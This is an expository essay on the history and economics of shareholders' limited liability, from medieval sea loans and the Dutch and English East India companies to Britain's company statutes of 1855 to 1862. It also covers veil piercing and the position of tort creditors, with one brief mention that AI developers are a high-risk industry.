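# Limited Liability: Why Joint-Stock Companies Have It and Whether It Suits High-Risk Technology

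## What limited liability protects and whom it leaves unpaid

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe the company's unpaid debts. A person who pays $100 for shares in a business that later fails owing millions loses only the $100. Business corporations almost everywhere now have this protection. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, reports that admirers have ranked the invention of limited liability with the steam engine and the discovery of electricity. The usual story is that investors would not have paid for long sea voyages, or later for industry, without limited liability, though historians disagree about when it began.

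Critics, however, point out that when a company cannot pay and its owners do not have to, the loss falls on someone else, who may never have dealt with the company. The problem is worst where a business could cause more damage than its assets are worth. People have worried about this with oil tankers and chemical plants, and now worry about it with the developers of the most capable AI models.

### Four features that usually come together

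A joint-stock company pools capital from many investors, who hold transferable shares. The term does not specify the company's legal form. Watson (2025), in *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism*, finds private joint-stock companies in Elizabethan England whose bookkeepers kept the common stock separate from the members' own money. Legally, the members were still partners, so they were personally liable for the firm's debts.

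Legal personality is a company's standing as a person in law, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. If such a company owns a hotel, someone who holds one of its thousand shares can sell the share but has no claim to a thousandth of the building. Watson recounts that when the UK Supreme Court returned to this point in *Sequana* (2022), Lord Briggs concluded that the view of the company as a separate entity had prevailed over the view of it as an abstract equivalent of its shareholders.

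Entity shielding keeps a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) gave it the name. Their *Law and the Rise of the Firm* explains it with a medieval merchant who is a partner in a cloth business in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, if the Bruges firm failed, its creditors could pursue the merchant's share of the Florence business on equal terms with the supplier of its raw wool. A careful wool supplier would therefore have to investigate Bruges and Rome before giving credit in Florence. With entity shielding, the supplier gets paid first out of the Florence assets and needs to know only the cloth trade.

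The strength of this protection depends on the type of organization. In a partnership, a partner's personal creditors can be paid from the firm's assets only after the firm's own creditors. In a business corporation, a shareholder's personal creditors also cannot force the firm to liquidate, so they can take the shareholder's shares but not the company's machines. Personal creditors have no claim at all on a charity's assets.

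Limited liability, also called owner shielding, prevents a company's creditors from taking its shareholders' houses and savings. A shareholder can be another company, so limited liability also protects a parent corporation from the debts of a subsidiary it wholly owns.

Each of these features can exist without limited liability. The ordinary American partnership has entity shielding, yet its creditors can pursue the partners' personal property. The London Assurance and the Royal Exchange Assurance, two marine insurers founded in London in 1720, were corporations with legal personality, but according to Harris their shareholders did not have limited liability.

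Firms can create limited liability partly by contract, without a statute. A firm can write into its contracts that the other side may claim only against the firm's assets, and many English joint-stock companies did so before the law gave them this protection by default. Entity shielding is much harder to create by contract. Every owner would have to obtain a waiver from every personal lender, and each would be tempted not to, because an owner who asks for the waiver pays the resulting higher interest alone while all the owners share the benefit. Hansmann and colleagues conclude that entity shielding is the feature that needs special law, and that firms can prosper without limited liability.

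They add one qualification in a footnote, and much of the modern argument depends on it. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so no clause in a supply agreement can limit what the owners owe to a pedestrian whom the company's truck runs over. Limited liability applies to such people only because the law imposes it.

### What the rule does not do

The term "limited liability" is slightly misleading, because the company's own liability has no limit. The company must pay whatever a court orders until its assets run out. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a corporation with $2 billion in net assets that causes $3 billion of damage. The company pays the first $2 billion, which makes its shares worthless, so the shareholders have in effect paid it. Limited liability spares them only the remaining $1 billion.

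Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury, determines whether the company is liable in the first place; limited liability does not. For some activities courts ask whether the defendant was negligent, while for others they apply strict liability, which holds the defendant liable for harm whether or not it was careless. What the shareholders owe matters only after a court has found that the company owes something and the company has run out of money.

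Limited liability protects lenders and managers as well as shareholders. A bank that lends $100 to a firm which then buries toxic waste may lose the $100, but it will not have to help pay for the clean-up. As Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) put it in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, "No one risks more than he invests." Managers are not ordinarily liable for what the company does either.

Shareholders and managers remain personally liable for their own acts. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs corporations formed in that state, exempts stockholders from the corporation's debts except where they are liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts". A taxi driver who injures a cyclist owes damages personally, even if the driver also owns every share in the cab company. *Limited Liability* (Carney, 1998) gives the general rule that managers are liable for what subordinates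 do only if they take an active part in it, and for the company's obligations only if they sign in a personal capacity. Stockholders' protection is also optional. The same Delaware provision allows a corporation to make its stockholders personally liable through its charter, and the owners of small firms give up much of their protection whenever a bank insists on a personal guarantee.

### Veil piercing

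In exceptional cases, courts disregard limited liability and make shareholders pay the company's debts, a practice called veil piercing. Judges have described their grounds vaguely, calling the company a "dummy" or its owner's "alter ego". Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that veil piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, began with about 2,000 American cases from legal databases and found that courts pierced the veil, holding shareholders liable for a company's debts, only in close corporations or within groups of related companies. Close corporations have few shareholders and no public market for their shares. Courts were more likely to pierce when a company had fewer shareholders, and they never did so to the shareholders of a public corporation. Someone who holds a few shares of a listed company has therefore faced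 almost no risk of being held liable for its debts.

More recently, Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined over 300 decisions in which courts had upheld piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the judges could rationally have found that the owners deceived creditors or siphoned assets out of the company. This is decent evidence that piercing is not random, but the sample excludes claims that courts rejected, so it can't show how many of those deserved to succeed.

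It is less clear whether piercing helps injured strangers much. Thompson found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, which is odd because tort victims never chose to deal with the company. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, found the opposite, with the highest piercing rate in fraud claims. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, report that piercing rates have fallen since Thompson's study.

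Courts have not reliably pierced the corporate veil just because a company owns too little. Hansmann and Kraakman point to a line of taxi cases, the best known from New York in 1966, in which cab companies had few assets and carried only the minimum insurance that state law required. That insurance typically covered a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident, and the courts refused to make the shareholders pay the rest.

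### Creditors who chose the risk and creditors who did not

Contract creditors, such as banks, bondholders, landlords, and suppliers who deliver before they are paid, chose to deal with the company and could set terms. They can examine the company's assets beforehand and charge for the risk of not being paid. If a higher interest rate is not enough, they can take a mortgage on the building, demand the owner's guarantee, or refuse to deal. Easterbrook and Fischel observe that the extra interest reduces the shareholders' returns, so the shareholders pay for their protection in advance. Carney describes this as generally agreed.

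A tort creditor is someone the company has injured who never agreed to the risk. People living downwind of a chemical plant, for example, do not inspect the company's balance sheet, and could not negotiate terms with it if they did. The company's owners alone decide how much property will be available to compensate the people it may harm.

The order of payment in bankruptcy makes this worse. In the United States, lenders with security over particular assets come first, and tort victims share what remains with the ordinary unsecured creditors. Suppose a failed company has $10 million. It owes $6 million to a bank with security over its property, $4 million to suppliers and $36 million to people it has injured. The bank takes its $6 million, which leaves $4 million to cover $40 million of claims, so suppliers and victims get ten cents on the dollar. Unlike the victims, the suppliers could have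 avoided this loss by asking for cash on delivery.

Some creditors fall between contract and tort. An employee hurt at work or a customer hurt by a product had a contract with the company, but may have known nothing of the danger. Hansmann and Kraakman would treat them as contract creditors if people in that position could, before the injury, assess the risk and decline to deal, and as tort creditors if not. They think judges already draw roughly this line when deciding whether to enforce a waiver of warranty. Workers owed wages are plainly contract creditors, but they are badly placed to investigate an employer's solvency, and Carney notes that six American states at one time made shareholders liable for unpaid wages.

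Most of the modern dispute is about tort creditors because there is little disagreement about contract creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman, who want shareholders to pay for corporate torts, would still keep limited liability as the default for contracts. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend the rule, concede that involuntary creditors bear an uncompensated risk, but argue that it is small because companies have their own reasons to insure. The two sides still disagree about how large the uncompensated loss is, whether it leads companies to take too many risks, and what it would cost to make shareholders bear it.

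The size of the loss is hard to observe, but asbestos gives some idea of the worst cases. By 1991, eleven major asbestos companies had gone bankrupt. The trust that took over most of the value of one of them, Johns-Manville, had run through its $1.7 billion after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. Victims can also go underpaid without a bankruptcy. If a company with $3 billion in assets does $10 billion of harm, its victims may well accept $2.5 billion, because a trial could bring them at most $3 billion and might bring nothing. The company then survives, and the $7.5 billion shortfall doesn't appear in any bankruptcy record.

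### Who pays after a hotel fire

Limited liability is one of several possible rules for debt that a company cannot pay. Hansmann and Kraakman compare two others using a hypothetical company that owns a hotel. A wealthy investor holds 5% of the shares, and two hoteliers with hardly any money hold the other 95%. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. The example is partly based on the Dupont Plaza Hotel fire in San Juan, which led to a lawsuit with 2,337 plaintiffs.

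Under limited liability, the investor's shares are now worthless, but the investor owes nothing more. Under joint and several liability, each shareholder can be made to pay the whole unpaid debt, so the investor owes up to $200 million. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes a part of the debt proportional to their shareholding, so the investor, who holds 5% of the shares, owes $10 million.

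Two other rules are double liability and controller liability. Under double liability, shareholders of a failed company can lose their investment and owe up to the same amount again. Shareholders of American banks generally faced this rule until the 1930s. If the hotel's shareholders had paid in $40 million in total, including $2 million from the investor, the investor could owe at most another $2 million after the fire. Under controller liability, those who control a company (here, the hoteliers), but not its passive investors, owe the people it has injured whatever the company cannot pay them.

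The last column of the table shows the case where the investor can pay in full and the hoteliers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages a court may order. For simplicity, the hoteliers in this case have no assets.

| Rule | Investor with 5% owes | Hoteliers with 95% owe | Victims collect, of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | nothing | nothing | nothing |
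| Double liability | up to $2 million | up to $38 million | $2 million |
| Pro rata liability | $10 million | $190 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability | up to $200 million | up to $200 million each | $200 million |
| Controller liability | nothing | $200 million | nothing |

So a rule can make somebody liable for the entire loss and still leave the victims with nothing, if that person has no money. Joint and several liability avoids this by letting victims collect the full amount from any owner who can pay, however few shares that owner holds. This gives a rich investor a strong reason to check the hotel's insurance and the other owners' finances, and perhaps an equally strong reason not to invest.

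If the hoteliers were rich too, the difference between joint and several and pro rata liability would mostly disappear. An investor who had paid the full $200 million could recover $190 million from the other two, and would end up $10 million poorer under either rule. But under pro rata liability, the victims would have to collect from each shareholder separately instead of collecting everything from the investor, which is manageable with three shareholders but much harder with thirty thousand.

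## How merchants financed long sea voyages before 1800

Centuries before the East India companies existed, merchants had contracts that dealt with how much an investor in a long sea voyage could lose. The usual story of limited liability is right that investors cared about this, but the companies' founding charters do not state what shareholders would owe if a company failed.

### The sea loan and the commenda

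In a sea loan, an investor lent money for a voyage and was owed a fixed payment only if the ship arrived. The investor bore the risk of storms and pirates, while the merchant bore the risk that the goods would sell badly. In Genoa in the late twelfth century, according to *Characteristics of Early Joint-Stock Companies*, a loan for a voyage to Syria usually cost about 50%, one to North Africa 20 to 30%, and one to Sardinia or Corsica 10 to 20%.

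In a commenda, which appears in Venetian records from 976, one partner stayed at home and supplied capital, while the other travelled with it, traded, and came back to account for the proceeds. The investor took a share of the profit instead of a fixed payment. If the traveller contributed only labour, the investor usually took three-quarters of the profit and bore any loss of capital alone. If the traveller also put in money, typically half as much as the investor did, they split the profit equally, and the investor bore two-thirds of any loss. Muslim, Byzantine and Jewish merchants used very similar contracts.

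Suppose a voyage from Genoa to Syria needs 300 lire. With a sea loan at 50% interest, the investor lends the whole sum and should get back 450. With a commenda, the investor supplies either all 300 lire or 200, with the traveller adding the other 100 in the second case. The table shows what each person gains or loses, after expenses, in a good year, a bad year and a shipwreck.

| What happens | Sea loan | Commenda, investor supplies all | Commenda, traveller supplies a third |
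|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sell for 500 lire | Investor +150, traveller +50 | Investor +150, traveller +50 | Investor +100, traveller +100 |
| Goods sell for 240 lire | Investor +150, traveller −210 | Investor −60, traveller 0 | Investor −40, traveller −20 |
| Ship sinks with everything | Investor −300, traveller 0 | Investor −300, traveller 0 | Investor −200, traveller −100 |

In the good year, the sea loan pays the investor exactly as much as the commenda in which the investor supplies everything. People may really have set rates in roughly this way. *Characteristics of Early Joint-Stock Companies* suggests that the fixed return on a sea loan could have been an estimate of the expected profit, which would spare the investor from trusting the traveller's accounts. Those accounts were enough of a problem that in 1229 Venice ordered travelling partners to report in detail how they had invested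 and sold, and to swear to it if asked, unless they had suffered shipwreck or robbery.

The investor never loses more than the original stake in any of these cases, but the ratios only determine what the two partners owe each other. If the traveller bought silk on credit in Syria and lost it on the way home, the seller would lose money too, and the loss-sharing agreement between the two Genoese partners would not determine whether the seller could pursue the investor.

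Dutch shipping partnerships had an answer to this. Merchants owned a ship in fractions, such as a quarter or an eighth, and were jointly and severally liable for the venture's debts. But Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2010), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, explain that when the claims exceeded what a partner had invested, the partner could abandon the share and owe nothing more. Investors in land reclamation had the same right. This was a cap on what outsiders could collect, and it came from custom. (Shipowners still have a legal cap of their own, which is separate from company law.)

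### From single voyages to locked-in capital

English and Dutch merchants at first paid for distant voyages one expedition at a time. The English partnerships that traded with Guinea between 1553 and 1567 sent two to five ships on each voyage, then drew up accounts and divided the profit. Dutch merchants did the same when they began sailing to Asia in 1595, and by 1601 they had sent 66 ships. The organizers of the first Dutch expedition held back two months of the sailors' wages as capital, which made the sailors investors too. The Amsterdam ventures lost no ships, and merchants who invested in all of them earned an average of 27% a year.

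It is not entirely clear what these investors would have owed if a venture had failed with debts. Gelderblom and colleagues class the early Asian ventures as partnerships for a specific purpose, whose members were generally jointly and severally liable. Harris traces them to the commenda, which had passive investors. Either way, Dutch merchants financed dozens of voyages to Asia before any state had chartered a company for the purpose.

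The English East India Company's charter of 1600 gave it legal personality, as "one body corporate and politic", but according to Harris it contained nothing about joint-stock finance or the members' liability. At first the company raised money separately for each voyage. Seven voyages between 1609 and 1612 paid average dividends of 174%. In 1613 shareholders committed their money for eight years, and the company kept winding up one fund and raising another until 1657.

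The Dutch East India Company (VOC) was formed in 1602 by merging rival ventures from several cities, under a charter from the States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic. According to *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), any resident could invest as much or as little as they liked, but if too much money came in, anyone who had subscribed more than 30,000 guilders would have to make room for others. Subscribers were to pay in three instalments, one for each of the fleets of 1603, 1604 and 1605. The company received a monopoly for 21 years, but investors could withdraw their capital after ten. It raised about 6.4 million guilders.

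The charter contains no rule for the company's failure. The closest it comes is a clause under which the 25,000 pounds invested by the States General would carry profit and risk in the same way as the other participants' money. The charter does not specify how far that risk extended.

VOC shareholders had been promised that they could withdraw their money after ten years, but they never got the chance. The company was fighting Spain and Portugal in Asia as well as trading there, and by 1609 its war costs exceeded 400,000 guilders a year. It kept ships abroad for more than three years on average, and those that returned were so worn out that refitting them cost nearly as much as buying new ones. Isaac Le Maire, a former director, protested in 1609 that ignoring the promised liquidation would be illegal and unfair. In July 1612 the States General let the company ignore it. From then on, shareholders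 who wanted cash had to sell their shares, which had been transferable from the beginning.

Both companies borrowed little at first. According to Harris, this was because the trade was extremely uncertain, the companies had few assets that a lender could hold as security, and no banks or bond markets were big enough to finance it. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2012), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, found that the VOC's Amsterdam branch took short-term loans of up to 400,000 guilders in 1604 and 1605, about a sixteenth of the company's capital. It did so because borrowing at 7% or less was cheaper than crediting shareholders with 8% for paying their instalments early. Shareholders in a company with so little debt have little to fear from its creditors, whether or not the law limits their liability.

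In 1613 the VOC, which was short of cash and owed dividends, persuaded its shareholders to take on extra risk. It arranged an unusual insurance contract in which the underwriters, for a 5% premium, would make up the difference if the goods brought back by that spring's fleet were worth less than 3.2 million guilders. Shareholders underwrote more than 95% of the sum. They agreed to back the company with more of their own money for a modest fee, although the usual account is that they would not have invested without a limit on their losses. Gelderblom and colleagues think the returns probably did fall short, but the company never claimed, most likely because it still owed many of the same people their dividends.

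### Whether the VOC had limited liability by 1623

Who would pay the VOC's debts mattered more as the company borrowed to expand. It owed about 5 million guilders by May 1620 and more than 8 million by March 1623, which was more than the shareholders had originally put in.

For most of this period, lenders relied on the directors of the company's six regional branches, called chambers, who borrowed in their own names and pledged their persons and goods. When the Zeeland chamber kept postponing payment of its import duties in 1611, officials threatened its directors with imprisonment for debt rather than seizing the chamber's property. In 1617 the directors of all the chambers signed a contract to share responsibility for future loans, with each chamber guaranteeing a part in proportion to its share of the capital. Directors who succeeded them had to sign it too.

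Bonds from December 1621 and January 1622 still carry the directors' personal pledge, but by July 1622 the Zeeland chamber was issuing bonds with no pledge, signed by its bookkeepers. Investors in Amsterdam seem to have wondered who was now responsible. In October 1623 the Amsterdam chamber resolved that the people who signed were not personally liable, and that future bonds would say so.

Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the VOC's shareholders had limited liability from the start and that its directors acquired it in 1623. They had previously read a charter clause about wage claims as protecting the directors from all company debts, but they revised that view after examining the surviving bonds. They do not know exactly why the directors felt confident enough to drop their pledge. Their best guess is a 1621 judgment, in which the Supreme Court of Holland and Zeeland ruled that the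 company, not its directors, was liable to investors cheated by clerks who had recorded fictitious share transfers.

Harris accepts the facts about the bonds but interprets them differently. In his view, the VOC had legal personality from 1602, although its chambers did not. Once the directors borrowed on the company's behalf instead of their own, they were its agents and the debt belonged to the company. Harris finds no evidence that anyone defined what passive shareholders would owe in an insolvency, whether in 1602, in 1623 or later. The question was never tested, because the Dutch state backed the VOC for most of its life and, when the company became insolvent in 1799, revoked its charter and took over its assets and debts.

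The two accounts also disagree about which legal feature came first. Harris argues that the directors could stop pledging their own property because the company had legal personality. Gelderblom and colleagues think the company acquired legal personality gradually, partly through the directors' refusal to be liable. They point out that the directors could not have claimed limited liability in 1617, because no entity existed that could take on the whole debt in their place.

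Harris has the stronger argument about shareholders. An agent who signs for a company is normally not personally liable for the debt, even if every shareholder is. The new bonds therefore show that lenders could no longer pursue the directors, but they are poor evidence about the other shareholders. The bonds were also contracts, so their terms bound only the people who bought them. The 1621 judgment may be more significant because the cheated investors had not agreed to excuse the directors, but it also concerned directors.

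Still, Gelderblom and colleagues describe lenders who first relied on the directors' pledges and then did without them, and passive shareholders don't appear as a source of repayment in either period. Everyone may well have assumed that these shareholders were safe from creditors. Because no court or insolvency tested it, such an assumption would have been weaker than a legal rule, but it might have been enough for an investor in 1602.

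### Company debts in English law

English law before 1800 contains several hints of limited liability. In 1653 the court of King's Bench held that a knight who owned East India Company stock could be subject to bankruptcy proceedings. Parliament overturned this in an Act of 1662, which exempted shareholders of that company and two others on the ground that they were not traders. The Act helped gentlemen who invested, but it settled only their status under bankruptcy law, not who would pay the companies' debts.

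Soon afterwards, Parliament heard a case about the debts of the Merchant Adventurers of England, commonly called the Hamborough Company. The company owed money to a physician named Peter Salmon, but the Court of Chancery had dismissed his claim. In January 1671 the House of Lords reversed the dismissal as far as it concerned the company, and directed Chancery to work out the debt and order the company to pay. If the company failed to pay within ninety days, its governor and assistants had to impose a levy on the members large enough to cover the debt. If they refused, the court could proceed against them for contempt. Any member who did not pay the assessed share would then be personally liable for it. If the levy came up short because some members had been wrongly charged, the court could order another.

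So the members of an English company could have to pay its debts, but they paid through the company and each owed only an assessed part, which is much closer to pro rata liability than to joint and several liability. The order also depended on the company's charters, which gave its officers the power to make such levies. Historians have inferred that where a charter gave no power to call on members for more money, creditors could not reach them. Harris agrees that this limited members' liability to a degree, but attributes the limit to legal personality, since the debt was the company's and a creditor could use only the powers the company had.

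Harris infers from the Bubble Act of 1720 that promoters did not expect limited liability to attract investors. Parliament passed the Act during the South Sea Bubble, when promoters were launching companies of every kind and speculation in shares was at its height. It banned businesses from acting as corporations or issuing transferable stock without a charter or an Act of Parliament, but it did not ban them from pretending to offer limited liability.

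This is fairly weak evidence on its own, since Parliament may have thought that any such protection came with being a corporation and needed no separate mention. But William Blackstone's survey of English law (1765) also omits members' liability when it lists the powers that every corporation has, including suing in its own name, owning land and making by-laws. Harris also searched digitized books for the phrase "limited liability" and found no use before 1773. Promoters began to give limited liability as a reason for wanting incorporation only towards the end of the century, though still well before the nineteenth-century company statutes.

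One of Harris's own sources, Stewart Kyd's treatise on corporations (1793), complicates his argument by explaining that after a corporation is dissolved, its members cannot "be charged with debts contracted by it, in their natural capacities". Harris replies that this is far from limited liability, because the debts disappear with the corporation that owed them. That is a fair point about legal reasoning, but the rule would have protected a shareholder just as well. Watson puts more weight on the continuity with later limited liability, concluding that courts consistently kept a corporation's capital fund separate even before any statute limited its members' liability.

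Harris's stronger reply is that the situation hardly ever arose. Bankruptcy procedures applied only to individuals, and creditors could not force an insolvent corporation to dissolve. The York Buildings Company was in financial trouble from 1720, after speculating during the Bubble, yet it survived until Parliament dissolved it in 1829. Its creditors sued it repeatedly over more than a century, but the litigation never reached the question of what the shareholders owed personally.

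### What the voyages needed from the law

The usual story is right that investors in voyages wanted to share the risk and cap their losses, and they had done both since the Middle Ages. For Dutch shipping partners, the cap applied even to claims from people outside the partnership.

Nobody has shown that the East India companies raised their capital because the law protected shareholders from creditors, and the English company is a particular problem for that claim. Gelderblom and colleagues credit the Dutch company (VOC) with limited liability but describe its English rival as having unlimited liability. They note that the English company took out several insurance contracts between 1636 and 1643, typically for the face value of its outstanding debts, and they think the main purpose was to shield its shareholders. If they are right, shareholders worried about the debts earlier than Harris's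 account suggests, since he dates the company's long-term borrowing to the years before the revolution of 1688. In 1685 it owed about £784,000, against £1.7 million of shareholders' capital. Shareholders had still invested, and the company dealt with the risk by buying insurance.

Locked-in capital is more likely to have been the legal change that mattered. In *The Emergence of the Corporate Form*, Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom, Jonker and colleagues (2017) argue that it let the VOC make long-term investments that the English company could not match while it was still repaying investors and raising new capital. They credit this for a Dutch lead in Asian trade that lasted two centuries. A comparison of two companies cannot prove that, especially since the VOC also had a much larger military effort behind it. But the mechanism is plausible, because investors who expect their money back when the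 ship returns have little reason to fund a fort or a trading post.

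## How limited liability became the general rule, 1800 to the 1930s

Around 1800, lawmakers began to treat shareholders' liability for a company's debts as a separate question from whether the company was a corporation. Over the next century, depending on the place and the trade, shareholders of a failed company might owe nothing beyond the price of their shares, a further fixed sum, a proportional part of the debts, or everything they had. Britain's statutes of 1855 and 1856, usually cited as the start of limited liability, only allowed companies to choose it, and the choices did not converge on limited liability until well into the twentieth century.

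### How liability became a separate question

After the Bubble Act, the Crown and Parliament were reluctant to incorporate new businesses. Lawyers therefore formed large companies by combining private contracts, partnership and trusts, with the directors holding the assets as trustees. These unincorporated companies had transferable shares but no legal personality, and Harris describes them as the first large firms whose shareholders were directly liable to outsiders. Courts treated the shareholders as partners, as Watson also finds, although the trust might have protected them. Insurance companies often limited their shareholders' liability in their policies, but those limits applied only to claims by policyholders. Promoters could now see that a joint-stock company could exist with or without limited liability.

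The Crown's charters of incorporation had followed a template that did not mention shareholders' liability. As promoters turned to Parliament instead, they negotiated the wording of each Act, and clauses on liability became more common. According to a commercial handbook of 1804, people sought incorporation mainly so that shareholders would not be responsible as partners.

Separating liability from legal personality also let lawmakers withhold protection from shareholders. When Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825, it allowed the Crown to grant charters without full limited liability. The attorney-general expected this to make officials more willing to grant charters. Over the next year, Parliament authorized joint-stock banks whose shareholders were jointly and severally liable. Harris points out that the separation therefore produced companies with unlimited liability first.

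Whether shareholders had limited liability mattered little until creditors could close an insolvent company and find out how much of its debt it could not pay. In 1844, Britain gave creditors a procedure for winding up companies. In the United States, federal bankruptcy law did not cover corporations until 1867, and it became important when many railroads failed in the 1870s.

### New York, Massachusetts and competition between states

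New York passed the first general incorporation law in 1811. It let manufacturers form a corporation without a special Act if the corporation's capital was no more than $100,000 and it lasted no more than twenty years. If the company had debts when it dissolved, its shareholders were responsible "to the extent of their respective shares of stock", and no further.

This wording has two possible meanings for someone who bought $1,000 of stock. The shareholder might lose the $1,000 and owe nothing else, which is limited liability, or might lose the $1,000 and owe up to another $1,000, which is double liability. Some historians have read the Act the first way and called it the first general grant of limited liability. New York's judges were unsure, and two lawsuits over the clause ran from 1816 to 1823 and from 1819 to 1826. The judges eventually settled on double liability. New Jersey and Connecticut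 later used the Act as a model.

Massachusetts chartered more corporations than any other state in this period but was slower to protect their shareholders. According to Carney, its first general statute, in 1808, imposed unlimited liability. After a wave of business failures in 1829, people argued publicly for a change. A twelve-page Boston pamphlet of 1830, *Reasons for repealing the laws of Massachusetts*, called for an end to shareholders' personal liability in manufacturing. The legislature changed the rule that year, so that shareholders owed only whatever they had not yet paid for their shares. (Whether the old rule had held back the state's industry is a question for a later section.)

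Limited liability spread through New England between 1816, when New Hampshire adopted it, and 1847, when Rhode Island did. Carney attributes this to demand for manufacturing charters and competition from other states. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, goes further, claiming that reasoned debate had nothing to do with it because states adopted the rule to attract businesses or avoid losing them. Competition is a plausible explanation for New England, where a mill owner could incorporate across a state border. If it is right, legislators had a reason to adopt limited liability whatever it did to creditors. That doesn't show the rule was bad, since states can also compete by offering something useful. LoPucki's claim is about American states. Britain also worried about losing companies to its neighbours, but Parliament debated the principle at length.

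### Britain's statutes, 1844 to 1862

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let promoters form a company by registering it. The company could own land and go to court, but its shareholders were liable for all its debts and remained so for three years after selling their shares. By March 1855, 914 companies had completed registration. Edward Bouverie, the minister in charge of the 1855 Bill, gave these figures in Parliament on 29 June 1855 (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*).

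Other companies already had limited liability because they had applied for it individually. Parliament had granted it by private Act to 136 companies in the previous five years, 76 of them railways. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, had received 204 applications for charters since 1837 and granted 113. Bouverie could find no difference between the gas companies that had obtained limited liability this way and those that had registered without it. He did not think the Board, his department, was competent to judge which companies deserved it.

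The Limited Liability Act of 1855 made limited liability available to registered companies generally, except for banks and insurers. The government first proposed a minimum capital of £20,000 in £25 shares. The Commons removed the minimum capital and, according to Hansard, negotiated the share value down to £10, a fifth of it paid up. The Lords then required at least 25 shareholders. Hansard for 11 August records that one supporter in the Commons complained that this requirement would encourage bubble companies, but another would rather accept it than risk losing the Bill.

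Few companies had obtained limited liability under the Act when the government decided to replace it. On 1 February 1856 Robert Lowe, who introduced the new Bill, told the Commons that 142 companies had applied to register under the Act and eight had obtained limited liability. He blamed a commercial crisis that had kept many of the others from paying up their capital. According to Hansard, his Bill let any seven people form a company by signing a memorandum that stated whether its liability was limited. The Bill set no minimum capital or share price. Creditors could no longer sue individual shareholders, but they could ask a court to wind up a company that left a £50 debt unpaid for three weeks after notice.

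The Companies Act of 1862 kept this approach. A company's founders could limit each member's liability to the amount unpaid on the shares, or to a sum the member promised to contribute if the company failed. Many businesses chose neither. Carney reports that as late as 1885, only about 10% of England's important firms had incorporated.

### What supporters hoped to gain

Lowe said that he was arguing for freedom of contract, not urging people to adopt limited liability. He meant that people should be able to associate as they liked and deal with others on any terms that satisfied both sides. He said that Parliament had first prohibited joint-stock companies, then treated them as a privilege, and should now recognize them as a right.

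The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill defended limited liability by arguing that neither shareholders nor outsiders needed the protection of unlimited liability. Shareholders wanted to be rid of it. Outsiders did not have to deal with the company or give it unlimited credit, so in his view they were legally entitled only to honest, public accounts of how much capital the company had to meet its obligations.

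The MP Edward Strutt rejected the appeal to freedom in a Commons debate in July 1855 (Hansard, *Limited Liability Bill*). He argued that the most natural principle of commercial law was that people pay their debts for as long as they are able, so anyone who wanted an exception had to justify it. He added that Parliament already restricted contracts that experience had shown to be dangerous. For example, a banker could issue a £5 note but not a five-shilling one.

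Supporters also wanted to give small savers somewhere to invest. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called the dispute a contest "between the few and the many" and said the existing law kept much small capital locked up. Lowe had received letters from working people who hoped to start a cotton mill with £1 shares. He admitted such schemes had not generally prospered, but thought it unjust to let the rich form companies while excluding the poor. Strutt thought these investors would be ruined. He wanted workers to put their savings somewhere secure at ordinary interest, or into a trade they could supervise themselves.

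Bouverie was more concerned about rich investors. He argued that unlimited liability frightened away prudent people with large fortunes and left companies in the hands of the reckless. He quoted a London solicitor named Baker, who had found that the best candidates for company boards always asked first about their liability and withdrew when they heard it was unlimited. Mill was more careful, telling a parliamentary committee that he had no personal experience of whether the law deterred prudent investors and could only reason about it (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*).

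Baker also had the best evidence of foreign competition. He estimated that in two years at least twenty companies with English capital and English directors had been formed in France solely to get limited liability. Each usually spent £400 or £500 a year on French fees, an office, and a manager who lived there and had few other duties. Baker was not neutral, since he had two more such companies waiting in his office, but he knew what his clients were paying. Samuel Laing, another MP, warned that without a change in the law Paris would replace London as the centre of European industrial enterprise.

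### Fears of fraud and speculation

The government was acting against the advice of its own Mercantile Law Commission, which had found no evidence that legitimate businesses lacked capital. In August 1855, according to Hansard, Lord St Leonards reminded the Lords that the commissioners had recommended a new board to decide all applications for charters. He accepted limited liability for companies with substantial capital, but worried about small traders. If the domestic servants of a wealthy neighbourhood set up a bakery with limited liability, he said, they could give it their masters' custom and ruin every other baker nearby.

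Earl Grey described how a fraud might work. Three people, who might be convicts released the day before, could register a company, pay its bills for a while and pay themselves dividends out of its capital. Their own auditors would approve the accounts. By the time the company collapsed, they would have taken out more than they had put in and would owe nothing.

Lowe thought the existing safeguards had made fraud easier. The 1844 Act required a quarter of the shareholders to sign a company's deed, but promoters could buy signatures for a shilling or a pint of beer. They then advertised the company as established by Act of Parliament. Lowe also argued that swindlers would prefer unlimited liability, because they could get more credit by persuading other people to pledge their whole fortunes.

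This answered Grey well, but it was a weaker answer to Lord Overstone, a banker, whose objection did not depend on dishonesty. Hansard prints in full the formal protest that he and Lord Monteagle entered against the 1856 Bill. They argued that the high profits of a risky trade are partly a premium for its risks, and that an honest trader keeps this premium in reserve for bad years. Limited liability, they said, would let shareholders take the premium and leave the risk with their creditors.

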